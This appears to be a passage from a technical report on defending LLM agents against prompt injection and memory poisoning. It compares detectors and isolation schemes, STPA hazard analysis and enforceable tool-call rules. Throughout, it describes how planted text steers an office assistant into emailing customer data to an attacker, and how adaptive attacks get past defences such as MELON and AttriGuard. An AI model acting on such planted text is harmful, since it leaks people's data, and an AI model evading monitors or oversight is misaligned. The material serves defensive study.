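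The two detectors performed almost equally on two older benchmarks, where the task was to spot unsafe actions. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. The large gap appeared only on the benchmark that NeuroTaint's developers built.

One setting may also favour NeuroTaint. Its threshold for similar meaning rises from 0.60 to 0.95 under what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the scenarios with no flow, NeuroTaint was less likely to give false alarms in the cases meant to test for them.

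The counterfactual test has its own weakness, because it predicts the second run instead of carrying it out. The same context can lead an agent to different actions on different runs, but the test returns a single yes or no. The model also outputs a confidence score for that answer, but Cai and colleagues caution that the score isn't a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the prediction is right nine times in ten.

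### AttriGuard: testing the cause before the call

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, does run the agent a second time, and it does so before each tool call. It tries to estimate how much the tool results are steering the agent:

CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c)

Here c is the proposed call, and pₜ(c) is the probability that the model requests it at step t. The term pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c) is the same probability in a hypothetical context where the tool results still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. A large difference between the two suggests that the tool results caused the call.

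Most commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard compares two runs. The second run keeps the agent's earlier actions but uses rewritten tool results, in which an instruction to send a report, for example, becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. AttriGuard allows the call if the second run makes the same call, and blocks it if the second run doesn't use the tool at all. If the second run calls the same tool with different arguments, another model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

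No standard attack succeeded when He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models released in 2024 and 2025. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, when there were no attacks, the agent completed 67% of tasks with AttriGuard, 58% with no defence and 38% with CaMeL, which plans before it reads any untrusted data. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard reduced task completion from 60% to 54%. Each task took about three times as long with AttriGuard as with no defence.

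The rewriting has to be strong enough to stop attacks. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, turning structured data into prose but leaving instructions unchanged let 12% of attacks through. Giving the agent only the rewritten text stopped every attack but reduced task completion from 71% to 62%, probably because details were lost. AttriGuard avoids most of that reduction by using the original text for the real run and the rewritten text only for the check.

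He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

MELON also uses a second run, but it hides the user's request instead of weakening the tool results. If the agent makes similar tool calls without the request, MELON concludes that the tool results caused them. The attacker got past this test in most cases.

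AttriGuard failed in 4 of the 61 cases on Gemini and 6 on Llama. In every failure, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website. The successful texts contained no command. They mentioned that the site had more information, so visiting it looked like a sensible part of the user's task.

The attack on the office assistant would probably succeed for the same reason. The false note contains a factual claim but no command. A rewritten version would still give the attacker's address as the billing address, so the assistant would send the same email in both runs. AttriGuard keeps factual claims on purpose, because an agent needs facts to do its work. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test removes the source completely, so it would find that the email depended on the note, but it would find the same if the address were genuine.

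### AgentSys: keeping raw text out of the context

AgentSys is designed to keep planted text from reaching the main agent. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTSYS* that an ordinary agent rereads planted text at every later step. In their tests of undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text was in the first result, 15% when it was in the second and 6% when it was in the third.

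In AgentSys, before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it needs, such as a colleague's name and email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields. The worker doesn't see the user's request or the main agent's context, and its own context disappears when it finishes.

Workers may call further tools. If one of those calls could change something outside the agent, a validator checks it against the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing any tool results. When the validator rejects a call, a sanitiser removes text that looks like an instruction and the worker tries again.

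Wen and colleagues tested each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Isolation only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Isolation accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The other parts stopped some of the remaining attacks and let the agent complete tasks that isolation alone had made it fail. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system. On AgentDojo, the success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks when a model revised the attacks after each failure. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

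The returned fields can still carry an attacker's text. AgentSys checks that the worker's reply is a valid object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but its text fields can contain anything. In session one of the office assistant, the main agent might ask for each supplier's billing address. The worker would do as asked and return the false one, which the assistant would save. In session two, the main agent would send the email itself, so the validator would not check it, because it checks only calls made by workers.

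AgentSys also does not label returned values with their source. The "memory" it manages is the agent's context within a session, so the long-term notes would need separate protection.

### When two sources have the same effect

A test that removes one source at a time can miss an influence. Suppose two supplier documents state that invoices must go through a new online portal, and the office assistant uploads the invoices there. If a tester removes only one document, the assistant still uploads the invoices because of the other. The tester would conclude that neither document mattered, even though the assistant would not have used the portal if both had been missing.

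The result is different when the agent needs both documents, for example because one names the portal and the other supplies the login details.

| Documents removed | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| First only | Upload still happens | No upload |
| Second only | Upload still happens | No upload |
| Both | No upload | No upload |

NeuroTaint tests for influence by removing sources one at a time. Cai and colleagues say that it reports both sources when they jointly cause a decision. That works when both are needed, but when either is enough, removing one leaves the decision unchanged, so the tests miss both. Text matching would still catch a copied address, so the problem mainly affects implicit influence.

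Xu and colleagues proved that, in general, if an input contains two or more interchangeable copies of some content, removing any one of them has no effect. They also tested methods on duplicated content, using a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing one input at a time scored 54 to 69, depending on the model, while Sightline scored at least 99.

Testing every combination of sources would solve this, but ten sources have 1,023 combinations. Removing or weakening all the untrusted sources together takes fewer runs. AttriGuard does this by rewriting every tool result in the second run, so one copy can't mask another's effect. This test shows only that some tool result caused the call, so an investigator would still have to find out which one.

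An agent with long-term memory is likely to duplicate a poisoned note. The agents that Yang and colleagues studied could write new notes that repeated a poisoned one, so one false document may produce several notes with the same effect.

### What memory has to store

Labels are useful across sessions only if they stay attached when the memory system rewrites its notes. In the algorithm by Costa and colleagues, each tool's description lists the stored data the tool reads and writes. Whatever the tool writes gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data it read. If the memory tool's description doesn't list the old notes it reads when merging them, the merged note can lose their labels.

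Merging also spreads taint. Suppose an employee tells the office assistant that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays, and the memory system combines this with the false billing address from the supplier document into one note. The note has to be treated as untrusted, so the delivery day becomes untrusted too. After enough merges, most of the memory could be untrusted, and the assistant could do little with it.

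Labelling each field separately would keep the delivery day trusted, provided ordinary code copies the fields into the new note. If a language model rewrites the note, the program can't reliably determine which source influenced which field, so the safe choice is again to give every field the joined label. A simpler rule would be to merge only notes that already have the same label, but that would leave more notes, some of which may contradict one another.

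For labels to work through summarising and merging, each note would need a record like this:

| Stored with the note | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Integrity and confidentiality labels | A check before a tool uses the note |
| The original source, and who could edit it | Tracing the false address to the supplier document |
| The earlier notes it came from | Finding and deleting notes that repeat the false address |
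| Any human approval, with the exact value approved | Trusting a checked address without trusting the whole document |

The program has to keep this record outside the text the model can edit. Otherwise, the model could drop a label while summarising, or an attacker could write a false one. The program should treat any note without a label as untrusted.

The record would also improve the counterfactual test. An auditor could use it to remove all the notes that came from the supplier document together, so that no leftover copy of the false address would mask the effect of removing the others. An attacker could still get round this by uploading the same claim in two documents, unless the auditor also grouped documents by uploader.

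## What does STPA find by treating the agent as a control system?

Labels can show where a saved address came from, but not whether it is still correct. Suppose an employee saved a supplier's billing address two years ago and the supplier has since given it up. The saved address would count as trusted because no outsider wrote it, yet the office assistant could use it to send customer data to a stranger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers this case because analysts start from the harm and work back to its possible causes, whether or not those involve an attacker.

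### Accidents in which no part fails

In older hazard analysis, engineers look for parts that can fail, estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the system and there are no feedback loops between parts. Those assumptions suited electromechanical machines but often don't hold for systems that depend heavily on software.

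One of their examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to switch off the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software had also started running early, to spread the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

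In another example, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them, and drivers couldn't drive them off. Ferry services stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson's premise is that safety depends on how parts interact, so a system can become dangerous even when every part works as designed. She therefore treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. The misdirected email is an example, because the search, the model, the notes and the email tool all worked as designed.

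### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The analysts then negate each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

For the office assistant, the first step might produce this:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
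|---|---|---|
| L-1: Outsiders obtain customers' information | H-1: Customer data goes to an address that doesn't belong to the intended recipient | Customer data must go only to addresses that belong to the intended recipient |
| L-2: A supplier delays its deliveries | H-2: A supplier doesn't have the invoice summary it needs | Each supplier must have its summary by the due date |

H-1 is a hazard even if the email reaches a mailbox that nobody reads, because in the worst case somebody would read it.

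"The notes contain a false address" would be a poor way to state a hazard, because it names one component and one cause. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes until later, because naming one too early makes it easy to overlook others. A firm that started from the false note might protect only the notes and miss the direct path from the supplier document to the email.

A constraint can also state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. The firm can't take back an email once it reaches an outsider's mailbox, so it would need a way to discover the mistake quickly and warn its customers.

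### The control structure

STPA's second step is to model the system as controllers that issue commands, called control actions, and receive feedback. A controller chooses its control actions using a decision rule and a process model, which is its estimate of the state of the thing it controls. Analysts usually draw the controller with the most authority at the top, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. A downward arrow means that a controller can give a command, which may not be followed.

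The office assistant has three levels of control:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The assistant's set-up | Add or remove tools, set folder permissions | Logs and complaints |
| Employee | The assistant | Make a request, correct the assistant, stop it | The assistant's replies |
| The assistant's model | The notes and the firm's emails to suppliers | Save a note, send an email | Recalled notes, confirmation that an email has gone |

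The model also gets information from the document search and the customer-file reader. Suppliers are outside the system because the firm can't control what they write, though it can control who uploads to the folder and how the assistant uses the documents.

Engineers decide what the process model in an aircraft's automatic brake controller contains, such as whether the aircraft has landed. The assistant's process model is instead whatever the context implies about suppliers and invoices, plus anything relevant that the language model learned in training.

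Leveson and Thomas look for missing feedback by working out what information a controller needs to fulfil each of its responsibilities.

| The assistant's responsibility | What it needs to know | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the billing department | Which address the department uses now | A saved note |
| Include only that supplier's invoices | Which invoices belong to the supplier | The customer files |
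| Send one summary a month | Whether this month's has already gone | None, unless the assistant saved a note about it |

The gap that matters for the attack is in the first row. The email tool confirms that it sent a message, but not who owns the address. Nothing in the loop would correct a false address until the real supplier asked where its summary was.

### Four ways for an email to be unsafe

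In the third step, analysts take each command and look for situations where it would lead to a hazard. They check four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. An unsafe control action is a command plus the context that makes it dangerous.

| Type | Unsafe control action for "send email" | Hazard |
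|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant doesn't send the summary when the supplier needs it | H-2 |
| Given | The assistant sends the summary when the address in its context doesn't belong to the supplier | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant sends the summary to a changed address before anyone has confirmed the change | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The assistant keeps sending monthly summaries to an address after the supplier has given it up | H-1 |

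Duration applies to a standing instruction to send an email every month, but not naturally to a single email, which the assistant either sends or doesn't. The assistant could also stop too soon, for instance by working through half a list of suppliers and then reporting that it had finished.

The information-flow systems covered earlier don't address the first row. They check a tool call before it runs, so they have nothing to check if the assistant never requests the email. An attacker could exploit this by uploading a document that says the supplier no longer wants summaries by email.

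An analyst would repeat the exercise for "save a note". Saving an address is unsafe when the note leaves out who supplied the address and when, because the agent can't tell in a later session whether the address was confirmed.

### Tracing the unsafe email to a false belief

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could still end in a hazard. Analysts call these explanations loss scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for this step, partly because new analysts can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set it out as four questions about where in the control loop the problem lies. Applied to the misdirected summary, they give scenarios like these:

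| Where the problem lies | Example |
|---|---|
| The information is correct, but the command is unsafe | The notes give the right address, but the model confuses two suppliers with similar names |
| The information is wrong, late or missing | The notes give the attacker's address |
| The command is correct, but the tool carries it out wrongly | The model writes the right address, but the email tool autocompletes it to another contact |
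| The tool carries out the command, but the outcome is still unsafe | The email reaches the right mailbox, which an attacker has broken into |

In the attack graph, limiting the email tool to a list of checked addresses looked like the most practical control. Among the STPA scenarios, it would reliably stop only the second, because the similarly named supplier, the other contact and the mailbox the attacker controls could all be on the list.

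The second scenario is the attack from the start of the report. As a control problem, it runs as follows:

1. In session one, the model saves the address from the supplier document. The note keeps the address but not its origin.
2. In session two, the assistant recalls the note. Its process model now contains a false belief about where the billing department receives email.
3. The model writes a call that would be right if the belief were true.
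4. The email tool confirms that the message has gone. The false note stays in memory, so the assistant will probably make the same mistake next month.

Only the first step involves the attacker. Suppose instead that an employee saved the supplier's correct address, but the supplier later let its domain lapse and somebody else registered it. The remaining steps would be the same, and customer data would again reach a stranger.

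The other methods would probably miss this version. The rules in the office assistant's attack graph start with an outsider who can write to the shared folder, so they derive nothing without that fact. An information-flow check would treat the address as trusted because an employee entered it. The old address might even be on the email tool's list.

The analysis therefore leads to a different requirement. The assistant should send customer data to an address only if an employee has confirmed that address with the supplier in, say, the past 90 days, using contact details that did not come from the shared folder. This would block the attacker's address and most outdated ones, if software could enforce the requirement on every tool call.

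### Adding deliberate interference

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to security. The resulting method, STPA-Sec, keeps the same losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions, but in the last step analysts also consider how somebody could cause each scenario on purpose.

For the office assistant, this leads from the stale address to a new attack. An attacker could find a supplier whose old domain has lapsed, register that domain and wait for the assistant's monthly email. The attacker would not need to upload a document, write a prompt injection or change the notes. A search for paths from untrusted text to the email tool would miss this attack, because the only text involved came from an employee.

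STPA-Sec also puts less weight on guessing who the attacker is. The firm needs a current, confirmed address whether the threat is a criminal, a careless supplier or its own out-of-date records. But the method doesn't help the firm work out how an attack might be worded or how likely it is to succeed against a particular model. The firm would still need tests like those in the MemoryDojo benchmark for that.

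### Which AI systems have researchers analysed?

Early applications of STPA to AI did not involve agents. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, a talk for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Schulker (2024) considered a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages each. Schulker argued that general advice on AI safety is plentiful, but that developers struggle to tell which parts matter for their own system. STPA could help because it connects the losses they care about to constraints on particular components.

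*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents three case studies: a model that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing system that learns from experience, and the use of image generators to draw storyboards. STPA's four steps worked for all three but needed adapting to models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. The resulting guideline, PHASE, is meant to help analysts spot harms that build up from several small problems, consider social causes, trace each harm to someone who can reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards.

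*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI company's internal research agent, which has access to a code repository and the web. It finds technical, human and organisational causes of harm that an unstructured analysis might miss.

Two later papers concern loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a single control loop in which people oversee a process that contains an AI. It links general ways that control can fail to features of AI. For example, an AI may process information much faster than its overseers, so their commands may come too late. The paper gives analysts a set of prompts to use on their own systems. It leaves out malicious people and interactions between agents, so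 it would not cover the attacker in the office assistant example.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at an invented AI company, which they based on public documents from real companies. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. They identified 22 unsafe control actions across seven commands. In one, the safety team is right to shut down the agent but does so only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the team has to wait for approval, or because a warning reaches it late.

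Their list of general loss scenarios includes false feedback, which corresponds to the poisoned note, and outdated feedback, which corresponds to the stale address. In their analysis, false feedback can cause an engineer or a safety team to leave a misbehaving agent running, while outdated feedback can cause an engineer to leave an agent with more permissions than its task requires.

The analyses differ in how much of an agent they represent:

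| Analysis | How it represents the AI |
|---|---|
| Schulker | Software that answers questions about documents |
| Rismani and colleagues | Three systems that predict, set doses or generate images |
| Mylius | A tool-using agent, with the program around the model, the file store, monitors and web access shown separately |
| Barrett and colleagues | Part of the process that people control |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A tool-using agent, shown as one controller that writes code and runs commands |

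Only Mylius's analysis comes close to the component-level detail needed to model the office assistant. But the program it covers resets the agent's memory between tasks, and the control structure has no store of long-term notes. An analyst would have to add one to study memory poisoning.

### What the method leaves open

STPA lists ways to reach a hazard but doesn't give their probabilities. The office assistant's analysis includes both a confused supplier name and a poisoned note, without showing which is more likely. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because public information about AI companies doesn't support estimates of likelihood or severity. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide to severe events with no precedent. That argument is weaker for an office, where misdirected emails are common enough to count. The firm could add its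 own records, and measured rates of storage and recall, to STPA's scenarios.

Analysts also can't prove that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find everything. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and more, and took less time and money. But they developed the method, and the comparisons they describe are with older techniques such as fault trees, not attack graphs or taint tracking.

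The four types of unsafe control action make it hard to overlook a question about a listed command, but they don't help an analyst find commands missing from the list. For example, an analyst who left Copilot's chat window out of the control structure would have had no row for the EchoLeak attack.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards from the same documents. Another analyst might, for example, add hazards under "wrong duration", where their table has no entry for any of the seven commands. One of the seven is to run shell commands, and a shell command that keeps running after the task has ended could well be dangerous. Writing down each step at least lets a second analyst find such a gap and dispute it.

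A language model adds a difficulty because nobody can write down its decision rule. Engineers can read a brake controller's code to see when it will brake, but they can't list the contexts in which the assistant's model will choose the wrong supplier even though its notes are correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA already deals with people, whose decision-making is also hard to inspect, but that an AI may differ from a person in its speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. The safest approach is probably to assume that the model may issue any command its tools allow, and to put the important constraints in ordinary software around it. The rules in the office assistant's attack graph rest on a similar assumption.

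The control structure can also go out of date. As with the cut sets, the firm would have to repeat the analysis whenever the assistant gained a tool. Replacing the model can also make the analysis wrong, even though no arrows in the diagram change. Using a different method alongside STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that a company could upgrade its agent overnight and leave its monitoring tuned to the old model.

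Keeping the analysis current takes work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months on it part-time. They found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, so the effort can be worthwhile. But an agent with 143 tools, like the one Takashita studied, would require considering 572 combinations of command and type of unsafe control action before writing any loss scenarios, even with only one command per tool.

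### Using language models to do the analysis

Much of STPA consists of filling in tables, so researchers have begun using language models for parts of it. Carlucci and colleagues had one model write about 250 loss scenarios and another group them into roughly 30 general ones. They treat the results as candidates, since a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) introduces a tool that automates the whole STPA process. A language model first proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill every slot with either an unsafe action or a reason why that type doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one.

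The researchers ran the tool with five models on a car's emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the four non-OpenAI models, each model's count usually stayed within a narrow range, so the choice of model affected the count much more than chance did.

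Since the code creates the same four slots for every command, most of the difference probably comes from how many controllers and commands each model proposed. If a model left "save a note" out of the office assistant's control structure, the tool would create no slots for it, and nobody would consider when saving a note was unsafe. A full set of slots can also hide a failure. DeepSeek's model gave incomplete answers for eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable", so someone has to check the logs to see what happened.

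The study can't show which model did best, because no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison or scored the models' results. The extra items on Claude's list could be real hazards, repetitions or mistakes.

In a part of the study called Meta-STPA, the researchers apply STPA to the analysis tool itself. The tool can, for example, invent a safety standard or lose track of which model wrote which result. From hazards like these, the researchers derived eight principles for running such a tool, including logging every model call. They also use 21 principles for writing the analysis. They then gave language models a description of the tool and checked how many of the principles appeared in the models' analyses.

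| Models | Principles for writing the analysis | Principles for running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability was the limiting factor. But the prompt already contained all 29 principles, so the Claude models did not have to discover them. The researchers also counted a principle as present if certain keywords appeared, and this count agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments of the same texts.

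In a controlled repeat of the test, stronger instructions did not lead the models to find more of the eight principles for running the tool, although an earlier, exploratory run had suggested that they did. With no principles in the prompt, the GPT models covered six of the eight, compared with three when the prompt contained them all. Over three runs, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0.

The instructions did improve the models' behaviour in a separate test. The researchers wrote 20 requests that invited mistakes, such as making up a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe control action, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 principles for writing the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. A firm that used a model to analyse its assistant would therefore do better to give the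 model specific rules for STPA than general advice.

The number of unsafe control actions identified can also change with the wording of the system's description, even when the system stays the same. Tetteh and colleagues described their tool in 66, 227 and 490 words, always with the same components, and the GPT models produced 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions respectively.

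## Can a hazard found on paper become a rule enforced on every tool call?

The hazard analysis of the office assistant led to the requirement that customer data may go only to an address that an employee has recently confirmed with the supplier. This protects people only if software checks the requirement before every email. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to derive such rules from an STPA analysis.

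### A leak without an attacker

In the example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent emails colleagues about the change. The email reveals details of the appointment.

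Nobody planted any text, so a defence against prompt injection would have nothing to detect. A second model could screen outgoing emails for sensitive details, but it might miss a private appointment if the title doesn't show that it's private.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by starting with the people affected. For each group, they list what it values, turn each value into a loss, and look for behaviour by the agent that could cause the loss. The user values privacy, for example, while the other attendees value prompt news of changes. Their version has no control structure and doesn't go through the four types of unsafe control action, so it is a looser search than full STPA. It produces two requirements, which they then rewrite as rules:

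| Requirement | Rule | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about an event give only its essential details, with no private information unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to people who aren't attending, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. | Data flow |
| After updating an event, the agent promptly tells all the other attendees | One email to every attendee must directly follow each update | Order of tool calls |

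A program can apply the first rule without judging whether an appointment is medical. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so nothing derived from it may reach him. But the rule isn't equivalent to the requirement. If the user wrote "moved because of a hospital visit" in the description of the work meeting, the rule would let the agent email that to Bob, who is attending the meeting, even though the requirement forbids it.

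The second rule is hard to enforce by blocking calls. A program can block all other calls until the agent sends the emails, but if the agent moves the meeting and then stops, there is no call to block. The program would have to send the emails itself or keep the task open.

### Block, require, allow or ask

Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of enforcement:

| Kind | Effect | Calendar example |
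|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The program always denies the action | Putting private event details in an email |
| Mustlist | The agent has to take the action | Emailing each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | The action needs no confirmation | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

The aim is to interrupt the user only when a decision could lead to a real loss. Developers can choose how strict to be. The strictest policy described for the calendar agent blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never send the emails that the second rule requires. Developers therefore have to check that the rules don't conflict.

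Looser policies avoid this conflict. The program could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, allow only emails that follow an approved template, or ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

### Who supplies the labels?

These rules depend on labels that mark which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues want tool suppliers to provide the labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP already lets suppliers describe some properties of a tool, such as whether it only reads data, but these descriptions are optional hints. Under the proposal, labels would be compulsory and would cover at least a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy. A program could then keep private data from any tool that sends data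 out, and ask the user about data labelled "unsure".

A supplier could still give a false label. Doshi and colleagues suggest that firms use only trusted vendors or require certification. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that the existing hints can also be false, because a server can claim that a tool only reads files and then delete them. It advised developers who need guarantees to use network controls or sandboxing instead.

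GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). However, MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists as an open question whether labels should apply to a tool's responses as well as the tool itself. The calendar agent needs labels on responses because one tool returns both the private appointment and the work meeting. In late November 2026, the draft was still not among the accepted or final proposals on MCP's official list.

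### What the Alloy search covers

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains the tools, the messages between them and the labels on each message. A condition called `private_leak` is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searches every possible execution up to a set length, k, for a counterexample to this statement:

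for every execution t with |t| ≤ k, if t obeys the policies, then `private_leak` is false in t

Without the policies, the analyser quickly found leaks, such as private data in an email to an outsider. With the policies, it found no leaks but did find safe executions in which the agent rescheduled an event and emailed the participants, so the policies hadn't simply stopped the agent from working.

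The result doesn't cover executions longer than k, and the paper doesn't give the value of k. The attack on the office assistant takes five tool calls, so a search limited to four would find no leak.

The analyser also assumes that every label and tool description is true. If the calendar mislabelled the appointment as public, the real agent could reveal it without making `private_leak` true. The check doesn't show that the rules work in practice, because no real agent ran under them. The paper leaves the program that would intercept tool calls to future work.

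### From a model to working checks

Three of the same researchers later tested working checks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026), which examined safety and security requirements for agents that handle airline bookings, control a car's functions and manage medical records. The team judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For 88 of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. The other five needed rules about data flow or the order of calls, the two kinds of rule in the calendar example. Such rules may matter more for the office assistant, since none of these benchmarks tests an attack that passes through memory into a later session.

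Some of the medical requirements came from an automated STPA tool, which produced 5,138 candidates. To keep the work manageable, the researchers randomly sampled 4% of them, had a model merge similar ones and sampled again, leaving 38. Random sampling is reasonable for a study of which rules code can enforce, but a firm protecting real patients couldn't discard most of its hazards this way.

The researchers then ran agents with and without the checks:

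| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same code defined and blocked them. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, although the airline gains could be due to chance. When a check blocked a call, it returned an error message identifying the broken requirement, and the model could then try a safer alternative.

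Translating a written policy into rules can introduce new faults. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The paper's compiler, also called NOMOS, uses ordinary code to look for such faults, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. The remaining rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

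Rules can also refer to the events that led to a call. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a language for its rules derived from Datalog, the language of MulVAL's attack graphs. A monitor intercepts each action and checks it against a graph of the messages and tool results that influenced the action.

### Agentproof: checking the order of steps in advance

Some developers build an agent as a fixed workflow, in which a graph specifies which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that extracts this graph from the code and checks it for defects, such as dead ends, before the agent runs. The tool can also remove every human-approval step from the graph and test whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it isn't, the approval steps form a cut set for that sensitive tool.

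Agentproof turns a rule about the order of steps into a small state machine. For the rule "human review must follow a drafted email", the machine starts idle, moves to a waiting state when the agent drafts an email, and returns to idle after a review. If the agent drafts a second email before the review, the machine enters a violation state. Agentproof explores every reachable combination of workflow step and machine state, so it covers all the paths in the workflow graph, including ones that tests never triggered.

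Under that definition, the rule is weaker than its wording suggests. The calendar agent would violate "an email must follow each update" only if it made a second update before sending the email. It could move one meeting and stop without sending an email, and still comply.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found that 5 had structural defects and 10 had no human-approval step. When they checked 15 rules about the order of steps, Agentproof found the violations that random test runs had revealed and one that those runs had missed. They note that these results show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in real agents.

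The office assistant has no fixed workflow, because its model may call any tool in any order. The firm would have to rebuild it, for example with an approval step before every email. The graph would still contain only the steps, not the data that passes between them, so the rule would be satisfied even if the employee approved the false address. Prompt injection is outside Agentproof's scope.

### ChainCaps: permissions that only shrink

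Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, follow the data instead. They attach a budget to each value, which is the set of places the value may still go. When tool t combines values x₁ to xₙ into a result y, the result's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₙ)

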